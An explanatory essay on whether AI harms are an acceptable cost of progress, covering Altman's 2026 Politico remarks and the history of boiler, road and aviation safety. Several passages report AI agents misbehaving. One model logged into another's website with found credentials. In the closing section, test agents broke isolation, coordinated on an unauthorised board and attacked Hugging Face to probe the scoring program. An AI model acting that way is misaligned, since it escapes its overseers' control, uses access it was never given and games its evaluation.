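# Is AI risk an acceptable cost of progress, and can technical safety work alone contain it?

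## The argument that progress has a price, and the terms of the debate

People who want AI to develop quickly often argue from history that every useful technology has hurt somebody, that the benefits were worth it, and that AI will turn out the same way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a version of this argument to Politico in October 2026, for the first edition of its technology newsletter Decoded. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

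*Omelette argument* is a handy name for the claim that people should accept AI's harms because all valuable technologies cause some harm and their benefits outweigh it. The name comes from the proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Altman did not use the proverb, and the name describes a pattern of reasoning that isn't specific to any one person.

### What Altman accepted and what he refused

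Brendan Bordelon, who interviewed Altman, had asked him where he disagreed with Anthropic, a rival developer whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Altman replied that AI has to be "democratized and put into people's hands" (Common Dreams, 2026), and that anyone who wants that has to put up with some of what people then do with it. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, quotes the rest of his answer. Altman would refuse a trade in which somebody promised no major hacks, no misuse and zero scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. He granted that his "lighter-touch" approach to regulation means bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI", which roughly means that people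 can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built.

That exclusion changes the claim a good deal, but some of the coverage left it out. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* ran the lines about hacks and scams without it, which makes Altman sound willing to accept any harm.

Altman also supports some government regulation of AI. In July 2026 he told reporters in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists have since backed a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require the leading companies to take in outside safety evaluators, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese version of the whole interview, he supports limits on frontier models (the most capable of their time) but opposes licences for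 models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happen as a result. Huxiu took the article from the WeChat account 动察Beating, which had condensed and rearranged the conversation, so the substance is probably Altman's and the phrasing the account's.

In 2023 Altman was already arguing that AI's benefits outweighed its costs, and the Miami Herald quoted him as saying that "we work with dangerous technology that could be used in dangerous ways very frequently". *Sam Altman* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that he told a podcast in October 2025 that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology".

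Altman's second argument, which people tend to confuse with the first, is about the concentration of power. He said he understood those who think AI so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and hand out the benefits, but he called that arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off". On Raj Shamani's podcast, which NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* summarises, he said AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of it, or if one person, company or country becomes far too powerful relative to everyone else. He added that he did not want OpenAI to be the only holder either. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, he linked the two dangers, saying that fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to the concentration of power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

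This second argument does not depend on any comparison with earlier technologies, so it could succeed even if the omelette argument failed. If strict control of AI is itself dangerous, then the risks of caution must be counted too. One weakness is that a single laboratory controlling everything is an extreme case, and Anthropic does not describe its policy that way. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the company's proposed rules cover only frontier models. Many policies lie between a monopoly and a light touch, including the limits at the frontier that Altman himself supports.

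### The argument in five premises

Defenders of the omelette argument usually state it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. All valuable technologies have done harm.
2. Their benefits were greater than the harm.
3. People could repair the harm, and they learned from it how to prevent more.
4. The people who suffered the harm had a fair share of the gains, or had agreed to the risk.
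5. AI resembles those technologies in all of these respects.

The argument concludes that people should accept AI's harms too. Most short versions end after describing the benefits, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. A technology can do more good than harm overall and still be a terrible trade if the harm is permanent or falls on people who got no benefit and never had a say.

Hardly anybody denies that valuable technologies have done harm. That premise is enough to reject a demand for zero harm, since a society that insisted on it would have no cars or surgery. Altman therefore has good reason not to promise "zero scams." But the premise doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable, or what kind.

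The claim about benefits looks just as safe, partly because it covers only "valuable" technologies, which are the ones that turned out well. Asbestos insulation and leaded petrol were also useful and had confident defenders, but governments in much of the world eventually banned them because they did too much harm. With them included, the historical record supports a weaker claim, that many technologies did more good than harm, some didn't, and people could not always tell which at the start.

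Critics who doubt AI's benefits focus on this point. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI CEO'su Sam Altman'dan AI açıklaması* lists job losses, copyright infringement, misinformation, and heavy energy and water use as prominent recent complaints. Altman responds with a forecast of what people will do with the technology, which is hard to check in advance. But his side has a good argument that going without AI would also do harm. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told foreign officials at a summit breakfast that the worst outcome is "that you are left behind". Huang isn't neutral, because Nvidia sells the chips, but his point still holds. If AI speeds up the discovery of a lifesaving drug, patients who need it will die during a year's delay.

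Critics who fear catastrophe focus on the premise about repair. After a fatal car crash, society recovers and redesigns the car or the road, even though nothing can be repaired for the driver. The premise therefore depends on people surviving and staying in charge, so that they can learn from the harm. These critics can accept it for cars and deny that it carries over to AI.

One of the clearer statements of their view comes from an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon, quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. He says recent loss-of-control incidents alarm him because such systems may copy themselves and spread, and because "as their intelligence becomes unbounded, so too does the damage they can cause". The size of the damage so far does not alarm him, and he thinks it is nowhere near the positive value of the technology. Citing a long record of small harms and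 large benefits does not answer him, because he accepts that the benefits have been greater so far but rejects the inference that they will remain so.

Other critics dispute the premise about repair for a different reason. They accept that cars and aircraft became safer but deny that harm alone brought this about. They credit laws, investigators and insurers, and argue that an industry that wants the same result needs the same kinds of institutions.

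Critics raise moral objections to the premise about fair shares and agreement, and mostly factual objections to the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, replied that Altman was asking society to bear risks so that companies could gain power and revenue. A critic like Marcus could accept every figure about benefits and still object, because the total can be large even if one group gets the gains and another bears the losses.

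The argument then depends entirely on AI resembling earlier technologies, and the resemblance has to hold in each respect separately. AI might have as wide a range of uses as electricity but, unlike electricity, fail in ways people can't recover from. The similarity in range of uses would not prove that people could recover from AI's worst failures.

Altman accepts only part of the argument. He applies it to hacks and scams but not to loss of control, so he agrees with critics focused on catastrophe that no benefit could justify some harms. They still disagree about whether anyone can have the benefits and the ordinary harms without also accepting some chance of catastrophe. Governments and companies choose rules, tests and a pace of development rather than individual outcomes, and each choice brings some probability of scams and some probability of much worse harms.

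A commentary that Huxiu printed with the interview explains the difficulty through venture capital, Altman's former field. An investor can tolerate many failed companies because each one loses at most the money invested in it. Copyright disputes and chatbots that make things up are similarly limited losses, but irreversible loss of control has no such limit. It can be hard to tell which kind of risk an event represents. The commentary's example is a model that, during training, used publicly available credentials to log in to somebody else's website, which could be a minor trespass or an early sign of unlimited harm. Many harms are easier to classify (a fraudster who writes better emails with a chatbot does limited damage), so the objection applies mainly to autonomous systems doing things that nobody asked for, where the damage is small so far and nobody knows how far the behaviour would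 go in a more capable model.

### The proverb and its critics

The proverb "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs" is French, and people used it in politics long before anyone applied the reasoning to computers. A doubtful story attributes it to François de Charette, a royalist commander in the Vendée, when he had to answer in 1796 for the deaths he had caused. Its bad reputation comes from its use in defence of the Soviet Union. In March 1933, during a famine that killed millions, Walter Duranty used these words in the *New York Times* and compared the Bolshevik leaders' indifference to casualties with that of a general ordering a costly attack. George Orwell responded to the proverb in his essay "Catastrophic Gradualism" (1945) by asking where the omelette was. He imagined its defenders replying that one can't expect everything to happen at once.

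The political theorist Hannah Arendt's essay "The Eggs Speak Up", written around 1950 and published after her death, opens with lines by the poet Randall Jarrell that reverse the proverb about omelettes and eggs. You can't break eggs without making an omelette, he writes, and that is what they tell the eggs. Arendt charged Stalin with making this reversal into a dogma. The old revolutionary belief was that a good result might require sacrifices. In the reversed form, sacrifices guarantee the result, and more sacrifices must bring it closer.

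In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin criticized the belief in a final and perfect arrangement of human life. If such an arrangement were possible, he reasoned, no sacrifice would be too great to achieve it, and there would be no limit to the number of eggs one ought to break for the omelette. Berlin thought it was impossible even in principle, because the things people value most conflict with one another. He observed that the eggs are certain to be broken while "the omelette remains invisible", and that people acquire the habit of breaking them.

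These criticisms apply less to AI than Altman's critics might hope. The people Arendt and Berlin had in mind killed on purpose, whereas a scam committed with a chatbot is a side effect that the chatbot's maker would prefer to avoid. Berlin also thought trade-offs were unavoidable, and he allowed that desperate circumstances might justify sacrifices for a near and definite goal. A person who accepts some fraud in exchange for a useful tool, and names a harm that he won't accept, is making the sort of limited trade-off that Berlin recommended. Berlin's criticism does apply to the more ambitious argument that AI will end disease and poverty for good and therefore any risk is worth running. People ought to be suspicious of a promised benefit so large that it would justify any amount of harm.

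Of the two, Arendt's reversal is more useful for the everyday version of the argument. The claim that society will build up resilience as bad things happen holds only if somebody investigates them and has the power to change what comes next. Arendt also warned in the same essay that people obsessed with the greatest evil of their age can overlook smaller ones. A policy that separates catastrophes from all other harms makes the rest easier to overlook.

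### Hazard, risk, alignment and two kinds of safety

Much of the later argument depends on a few terms that people blur in ordinary speech. One example illustrates several of them. In Huxiu's version of the interview, Altman says that current models can access his private email, his messages and all his work documents, and that he would never release a model unless he was confident it would stay within its permissions.

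A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the assistant's access to the mailbox. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The risk can be lowered without removing the hazard, for example by letting the assistant read the mail but requiring approval before it sends or deletes anything. The assistant still has access to the mailbox, but fewer things can go wrong, and a person can catch some of those that do.

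*Irreversible harm* is harm that nobody can undo. If an AI assistant deletes a backed-up folder, the harm is reversible. But if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and thousands of people copy them, nobody can recall the copies. Human extinction and a lasting loss of control over AI are the extreme cases.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An assistant is misaligned in a small way if it can follow an instruction not to open the payroll folder but opens it anyway because that is the quickest way to finish a task. According to Huxiu, OpenAI halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after an internal alignment evaluation; Altman would not give the measurements, but he said that a new model has to respect boundaries better than its predecessor and cause fewer unexpected side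 effects.

A *technical* approach to safety works on the AI system and its safeguards, including how developers train, test, contain and monitor the system. Requiring approval before the assistant sends mail is a technical measure. A *sociotechnical* approach also covers the people, organisations, incentives and rules around the system. Decoded asked Altman about reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for passing confidential information to an outside organisation. In Huxiu's version, he would not discuss the individuals. He said that OpenAI supports outside testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but that people must honour confidentiality agreements. Testing is technical work, while confidentiality agreements, which can determine who learns that a model failed, belong to the sociotechnical side and can matter as much to public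 safety as the quality of the tests.

### Two questions that people run together

Whether the risk from AI is worth taking and whether technical work can make it worth taking are separate questions, and people can answer them in any combination. Someone could think the benefits are large enough to justify considerable danger, yet consider safety engineering nearly hopeless. Someone else could trust the engineers completely and still object that nobody asked the people who will live with whatever risk remains.

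Engineers use the term *tolerable risk* for the level of risk that a regulator or a society permits in return for a benefit. Technical work can lower a risk and sometimes measure the reduction, but it can't settle what level is tolerable, because that depends on what the benefit is worth, who receives it and who has the right to decide. For harms such as scams or stolen passwords, a rough answer is often enough, since people can tighten the rules after the first bad year. For an irreversible loss, they would need the answer beforehand, along with some assurance that the engineering had brought the risk down to the permitted level.

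Altman appears to expect a lot from engineering. In the version that Huxiu published, he complains that Anthropic's head of safety publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent, and he says that a safety chief's job is to use engineering to bring that number to zero. This is a good attitude to the job, but engineering can achieve it only if tests and safeguards can show that the risk from a given model is close to nothing, and if the number depends mainly on what the engineers control. Even if OpenAI's engineers succeeded completely with their own models, a competitor in a hurry could release a less safe one, or a thief could copy a safe model and strip out the safeguards, so the chance of catastrophe would still be above zero.

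## How cars, boilers and aircraft became safer

The omelette argument depends on people learning from harm how to prevent more of it. When they have, they have usually gone through the same steps: an accident happens, people notice it, somebody finds the cause, somebody designs a fix, and somebody with enough power makes everyone adopt it. This process took more than twenty years for American steamboats in the nineteenth century.

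In 1830 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The accident was widely known, but nobody knew for certain why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find the cause. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

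Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft. When the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, but the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the metal no longer covered by water. The remedy was a pump that could run while the boat was docked. Rivermen called it the "doctor", and it came into wide use shortly before 1852.

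Congress passed a weak law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. The first told inspectors to examine boilers but gave them no criteria, and their only pay was the $5 that the boat's owner gave them for each inspection. The second ended that payment by owners, required a yearly test of each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and let inspectors license engineers.

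### British roads

Britain's "red flag" Act of 1865 limited steam-driven road locomotives to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. There were no petrol cars yet. Opponents of regulation often cite the "red flag" laws as a warning that caution holds back inventions, but safety may not have been the only motive for them. According to Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*, Parliament passed the Acts to protect the railways from competition by steam coaches.

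Parliament dropped the national flag requirement in 1878, according to Motor Sport's *Red flag*, though many accounts say it lasted until 1896. Local authorities could still require a flag, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), but the law didn't specify its size. Henry Hewetson, Benz's agent in England, enraged the police by giving his small son a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it as the flag.

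In 1896 Parliament replaced the remaining restrictions on cars with a speed limit of 14 mph, which it soon raised to 20. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. The people who tell this story are right that a rule written for steam engines held back the car for a few years because nobody revised it in time.

Drivers ignored the new limits. In 1930 the transport minister, Herbert Morrison, argued that Parliament had no right to enforce a speed limit that its own members didn't observe, and Parliament abolished speed limits for cars. Hansard's *Road Accidents Statistics* gives an official figure of 7,343 deaths in 1934, when only about one household in ten owned a car. Most of the dead were pedestrians and cyclists. In 1935 a limit of 30 mph took effect in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it, with more than 75,000 fines in the first full year. Deaths fell 11 per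 cent that year, to 6,502.

The speed limit may not explain the whole drop, since deaths had also fallen by 8 per cent in 1931, the first year without a limit. Both times, Parliament had made several other changes. The 1930 Act made drivers insure themselves against injuring others, and the 1934 Act introduced a compulsory driving test. One year's figures can't separate the effects of these changes. Deaths stayed near 6,600 a year until the war while the number of vehicles kept growing, which is probably better evidence that the 1934 reforms worked.

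British road deaths reached their peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966. UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout* credits the decline since to measures including a general 70 mph speed limit, a drink-driving limit, compulsory seat belts, better junctions and better cars. Britain has 23 times as many vehicles as in 1926, but annual deaths fell below 2,000 for the first time in 2010. There were 1,538 in 2025, according to TRL (2026), a transport research organisation.

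Many of these safety measures needed both engineers and lawmakers, so the credit cannot be divided neatly between them. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but a belt protects only people who wear it. The Australian state of Victoria passed a law in 1970 making it compulsory to wear one, and road deaths there fell by 13 per cent in a year. Britain did not make belts compulsory in front seats until 1983.

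Better cars alone now seem to achieve less. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* describes a flatter trend since 2010, although carmakers kept adding safety equipment throughout. Bodyshop Magazine's *Killed or seriously injured casualties on UK roads rise* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of fatal collisions in 2025 involved speed, alcohol or drugs, a missing seat belt or a mobile phone. Engineers could address these too, for example with devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car, but somebody would have to make drivers accept them.

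### Steam boilers in factories

France and Britain tried opposite policies on factory boilers. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, explains that France started regulating them in 1823, before any had exploded there. In 1828 the French government set the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall by a formula:

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the wall thickness, *d* is the boiler's diameter and *n* is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. Wider boilers and those that ran at higher pressure needed thicker walls. The formula included a large safety margin because officials wanted boilers to remain strong after years of wear. State mining engineers checked each boiler from the outside once a year.

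Britain had no such rules for factories, and boiler explosions killed more people as steam power spread. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. The country learned little from these accidents because coroners investigated only when somebody died, their juries knew nothing about engineering, and the usual verdict was accidental death. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". In 1870 the coroner at Barnstaple asked for public money to have an expert examine a burst boiler, and the Home Office refused.

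The first organised response came from industry. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers formed an association to inspect members' boilers. He openly said he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon took over most of this work. One of them charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it, so its customers were mainly paying for prevention. Inspectors came up to five times a year and looked inside for corrosion. They understood that many boilers exploded because they had worn out, a problem the French formula dealt with only indirectly. Insurers also shared their findings, and in 1872 Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* published brief accounts from one company's files.

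Fressoz thinks highly of this system. In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, but only about 2 in every 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. Bartrip is less impressed, because inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of British boilers in 1870 and couldn't shut down a dangerous one. Witnesses at the time also suggested that the firms that paid for inspection were the careful ones, which probably explains some of the difference in explosion rates. Deaths did fall, from about 70 a year in the 1860s to about 30 by the mid-1880s. But in the meantime manufacturers had switched from wrought iron to mild steel and started riveting by machine, and an 1880 law had made employers liable for more injuries to their workers. Bartrip doesn't claim to know how much each of these contributed.

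A comparison between countries helps, because similar boilers were in use in all of them. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

American boilers exploded about nine times as often as German ones. Engineers everywhere could read about good boiler design, so ignorance can't explain most of the difference. The United States had no safety standards for boilers on land, and insurers had too few customers to make up for that. Fressoz adds that many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills. That accounts for only part of the difference, judging by an insurer's count in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, which lists 47 of the 170 American explosions in 1880 at sawmills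 and other woodworking mills.

American law changed after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote a design code, published in 1915, which most states later adopted as law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

### Commercial aviation

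Around 1960, in the first years of jet travel, airlines had tens of fatal accidents per million flights, although there were so few jets that a handful of crashes could produce that rate. The rate fell to a few per million by the 1970s and has been well below one in recent years. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

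The Comet airliner shows why finding the right cause matters. In January 1954 one of these British jets broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline stopped flying them while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with possible causes, particularly fire. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as repeated flights would, until the metal split. The cause was metal fatigue, which the earlier changes had not addressed.

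Governments later gave this kind of investigation to permanent bodies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does it. Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so it can criticise the aviation regulator. But it can only recommend fixes, and the regulator decides whether to require them. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives witnesses less reason to hide things.

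Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

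Engineers contributed reliable jet engines, better navigation and an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Regulators made that alarm compulsory on large airliners after the Virginia crash. Insurers have mattered less than they did for boilers, because governments were already inspecting and licensing aircraft. Public fear also helped, since even mistaken fear puts pressure on airlines and politicians. Langlois and colleagues mention a finding that Americans in the 1980s believed flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer.

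### Does safety arrive by itself?

Steamboats are the best evidence for some people's view that any technology becomes safe as it matures. Langlois and colleagues estimate that steamboat explosions fell from 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to less than 0.006 in 1851. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. They credit many small improvements by mechanics and boat-builders, and a trend towards fewer owners per boat, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew.

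But traffic grew faster than the explosion rate fell. Multiplying the explosion rate by the mileage gives about 4 explosions in 1825 and about 10 in 1851, so the number more than doubled even though travel became much safer for each passenger.

The stronger law then made a large difference. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without it, and the actual rate for 1853–60 averaged a little over a third of that estimate. The projected rate for 1860 was still higher than the actual rate in 1853, so the law seems to have brought the improvement forward by at least seven years. This is a generous estimate of the law's effect, because it includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1852. The law also did not end the danger. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded and sank near Memphis, killing between 1,500 and more than 1,800 people, according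 to *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025).

The other cases fit the theory less well. Factories had used steam engines for about a century by the 1880s, yet American boilers were still exploding at four times the British rate. Britain's inspection system was voluntary, but its founders set it up because they expected the government to step in if they did nothing. Technologies tend to improve without anyone's orders, but how quickly they become safe, and whether the improvement reaches careless owners, has depended heavily on whether other people could make demands of the owners.

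### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people who want dangers prevented in advance misunderstand where safety comes from. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasts *anticipation*, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with *resilience*, which means being able to cope with unexpected dangers and learn from them. He argued that resilience is usually better.

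Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thinkers, quotes his conclusion that "there can be no safety without risk". He argues that nobody can predict most of the ways a new technology will go wrong, so a society that tries to prevent everything will spend heavily on dangers that never appear and be unprepared for the ones that do. Small trials reveal the real dangers while the damage is still limited. Precautions also carry risks. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody understands. A rule that makes today's safest practice compulsory can also stop people from finding a safer one.

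Some early rules for gas and steam may have created new dangers. In 1820 the City of London stopped a gasworks from dumping liquid waste in the Thames. According to Fressoz, the company then had to change how it purified its gas, which made the gas more dangerous for customers. In France, one rule required a safety valve to be locked so that workers couldn't tamper with it. Manufacturers in Mulhouse objected that they could no longer check whether the valve was stuck.

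But Fressoz also gives an example of successful anticipation. France set standards for gas storage tanks in the 1820s, before any accident there. London's gas companies, left to learn by experience, made tanks out of old beer barrels. In 1865 a gas tank exploded in London and killed 12 people. Seven years later the city got an oversight board, which adopted practices France had introduced half a century before. French safety rules don't seem to have prevented innovation either. The boiler rules required thick walls on wide boilers, which encouraged the development of a boiler that heated water in narrow tubes and was much less likely to explode.

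Trial and error also requires somebody to correct the errors. British factories had hundreds of boiler explosions in the mid-1800s, and coroners' juries blamed most of them on bad luck. Wildavsky's opponents could add that a trial needn't involve the public. The Franklin Institute, for example, learned a great deal by deliberately blowing up boilers in a quarry.

Wildavsky himself accepted the most serious limit to his argument. Small errors are useful because people survive them and can do better next time, but *Searching for Safety* allows that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had said that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His followers now apply his work to AI, as AEI (2024), an American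 think tank, did in criticising a Californian AI safety bill. Their argument is strong for ordinary harms, but to extend it to irreversible ones they would first have to show that he would have chosen resilience there too, and his own writing suggests otherwise.

### Why history contains only survivable failures

Humanity survived every technology in the historical record. This would be true however dangerous those technologies had been, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to write the history.

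Suppose a civilisation invents ten technologies, and each has a 5 per cent chance of destroying it. It has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten (0.95^10). If it survives, its historians will see ten technologies that caused some accidents and turned out well. Historians in a civilisation whose inventions could never have destroyed it would see the same thing, so neither group can work out from past successes which civilisation it lives in. A perfect record is clearly weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer from their own survival.

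History is still useful despite the selection problem, which applies to the simple inference that the next technology will be survivable because all the earlier ones were. People know from physics, without needing a survival record, that a boiler can destroy a factory but not a continent. They can also learn from near misses, since they live to study them.

Lists of success stories also leave out technologies that people abandoned. Aeroplanes became safer, but passenger airships were aircraft too, and airlines gave up on them after a series of disasters that ended with the *Hindenburg* in 1937.

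### Five conditions for learning from accidents

Each step in the process can fail, and the cases above suggest what it needs in order to work:

1. Each failure is survivable. A boiler explosion could kill everyone in a building, but other people remained to investigate it and build a better boiler.
2. The failure is visible. United's near miss in 1974 was visible to United but not to TWA, whose crew then made the same mistake.
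3. People can find its cause. The Comet's engineers responded quickly to the first crash, but they were guessing, and the second crash followed within weeks of the plane's return.
4. The fix arrives in time and still fits the technology. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second one crashed in March 2019, before the new software was ready, and killed 157 people. The red flag laws had the opposite problem, since they were still in force when the vehicles they suited had given way to lighter ones.
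5. Somebody has the authority to impose the fix. British insurers could find a dangerous boiler and refuse to insure it, but the owner could go on using it.

A society can often supply a missing condition later, though people die in the meantime. Americans ran steamboats for years before they learned why boilers burst, and factory boilers for decades before anyone could impose a standard. They were able to do both because almost everyone in the country survived each explosion. A society that doesn't survive a failure can't investigate it or pass a law afterward.

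## Whether AI can be made safer by learning from its failures

OpenAI tries to learn from failures through what it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases a system in steps, watches what goes wrong, and strengthens the safeguards in response. An early case was the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from smallest to largest, while looking for signs of misuse.

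The argument for working this way resembles Wildavsky's case for trial and error. A company's testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try, so some faults appear only after release. Gradual release also lets schools, banks and legislators adjust to a modest system before a stronger one arrives. If a company kept improving its models in secret until it was satisfied with them, the public would have to cope with several years of progress at once. OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. It added that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case it would change its plans.

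### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller defence of gradual learning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A laboratory can announce a new model in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to use it has to wait for a product, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor call this last, slow stage *diffusion*, and it gives people many chances to notice a fault.

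They use the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. No organisation would give such a machine more important work, so a system that misreads instructions should fail while the stakes are low. They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

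They also think that developers rely too much on alignment. Other controls include circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and *least privilege*, the rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. They expect companies to adopt such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Their best evidence is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that market pressure did not restrain social media companies in the same way, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

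Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that the argument from diffusion doesn't cover every danger, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. Against misuse they rely on resilience, in much the sense that Wildavsky gave the word. When worms first spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws and got better at issuing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For a while, though, a 15-year-old could bring down a leading shopping site. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's arrival to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids, whose defences are weak. They still prefer resilience to restricting models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and a restriction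 would delay misuse by only that long.

They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because some of its abilities emerge without its developers' knowledge. Such abilities are also a problem for iterative deployment, because a release planned as a small step may greatly increase the danger if the new model can do something its maker doesn't know about. Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology continuous with earlier ones.

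Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind today's AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker see safety as part of ordinary engineering. LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made them very reliable. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker described AI as a technology that people develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He borrowed the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, since they just call it building bridges.

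Russell disagreed with how Pinker used it. He replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so its existence is no reason for them to stop.

Pinker has since argued, in a 2026 open letter quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, even a very capable AI would make mistakes that people could catch. Alexander replies that each generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything. Pinker could still be right about experiments, but a better system might need fewer of them and might run them faster than anyone could follow.

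### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran about 1,200 *agents*, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but the isolation failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

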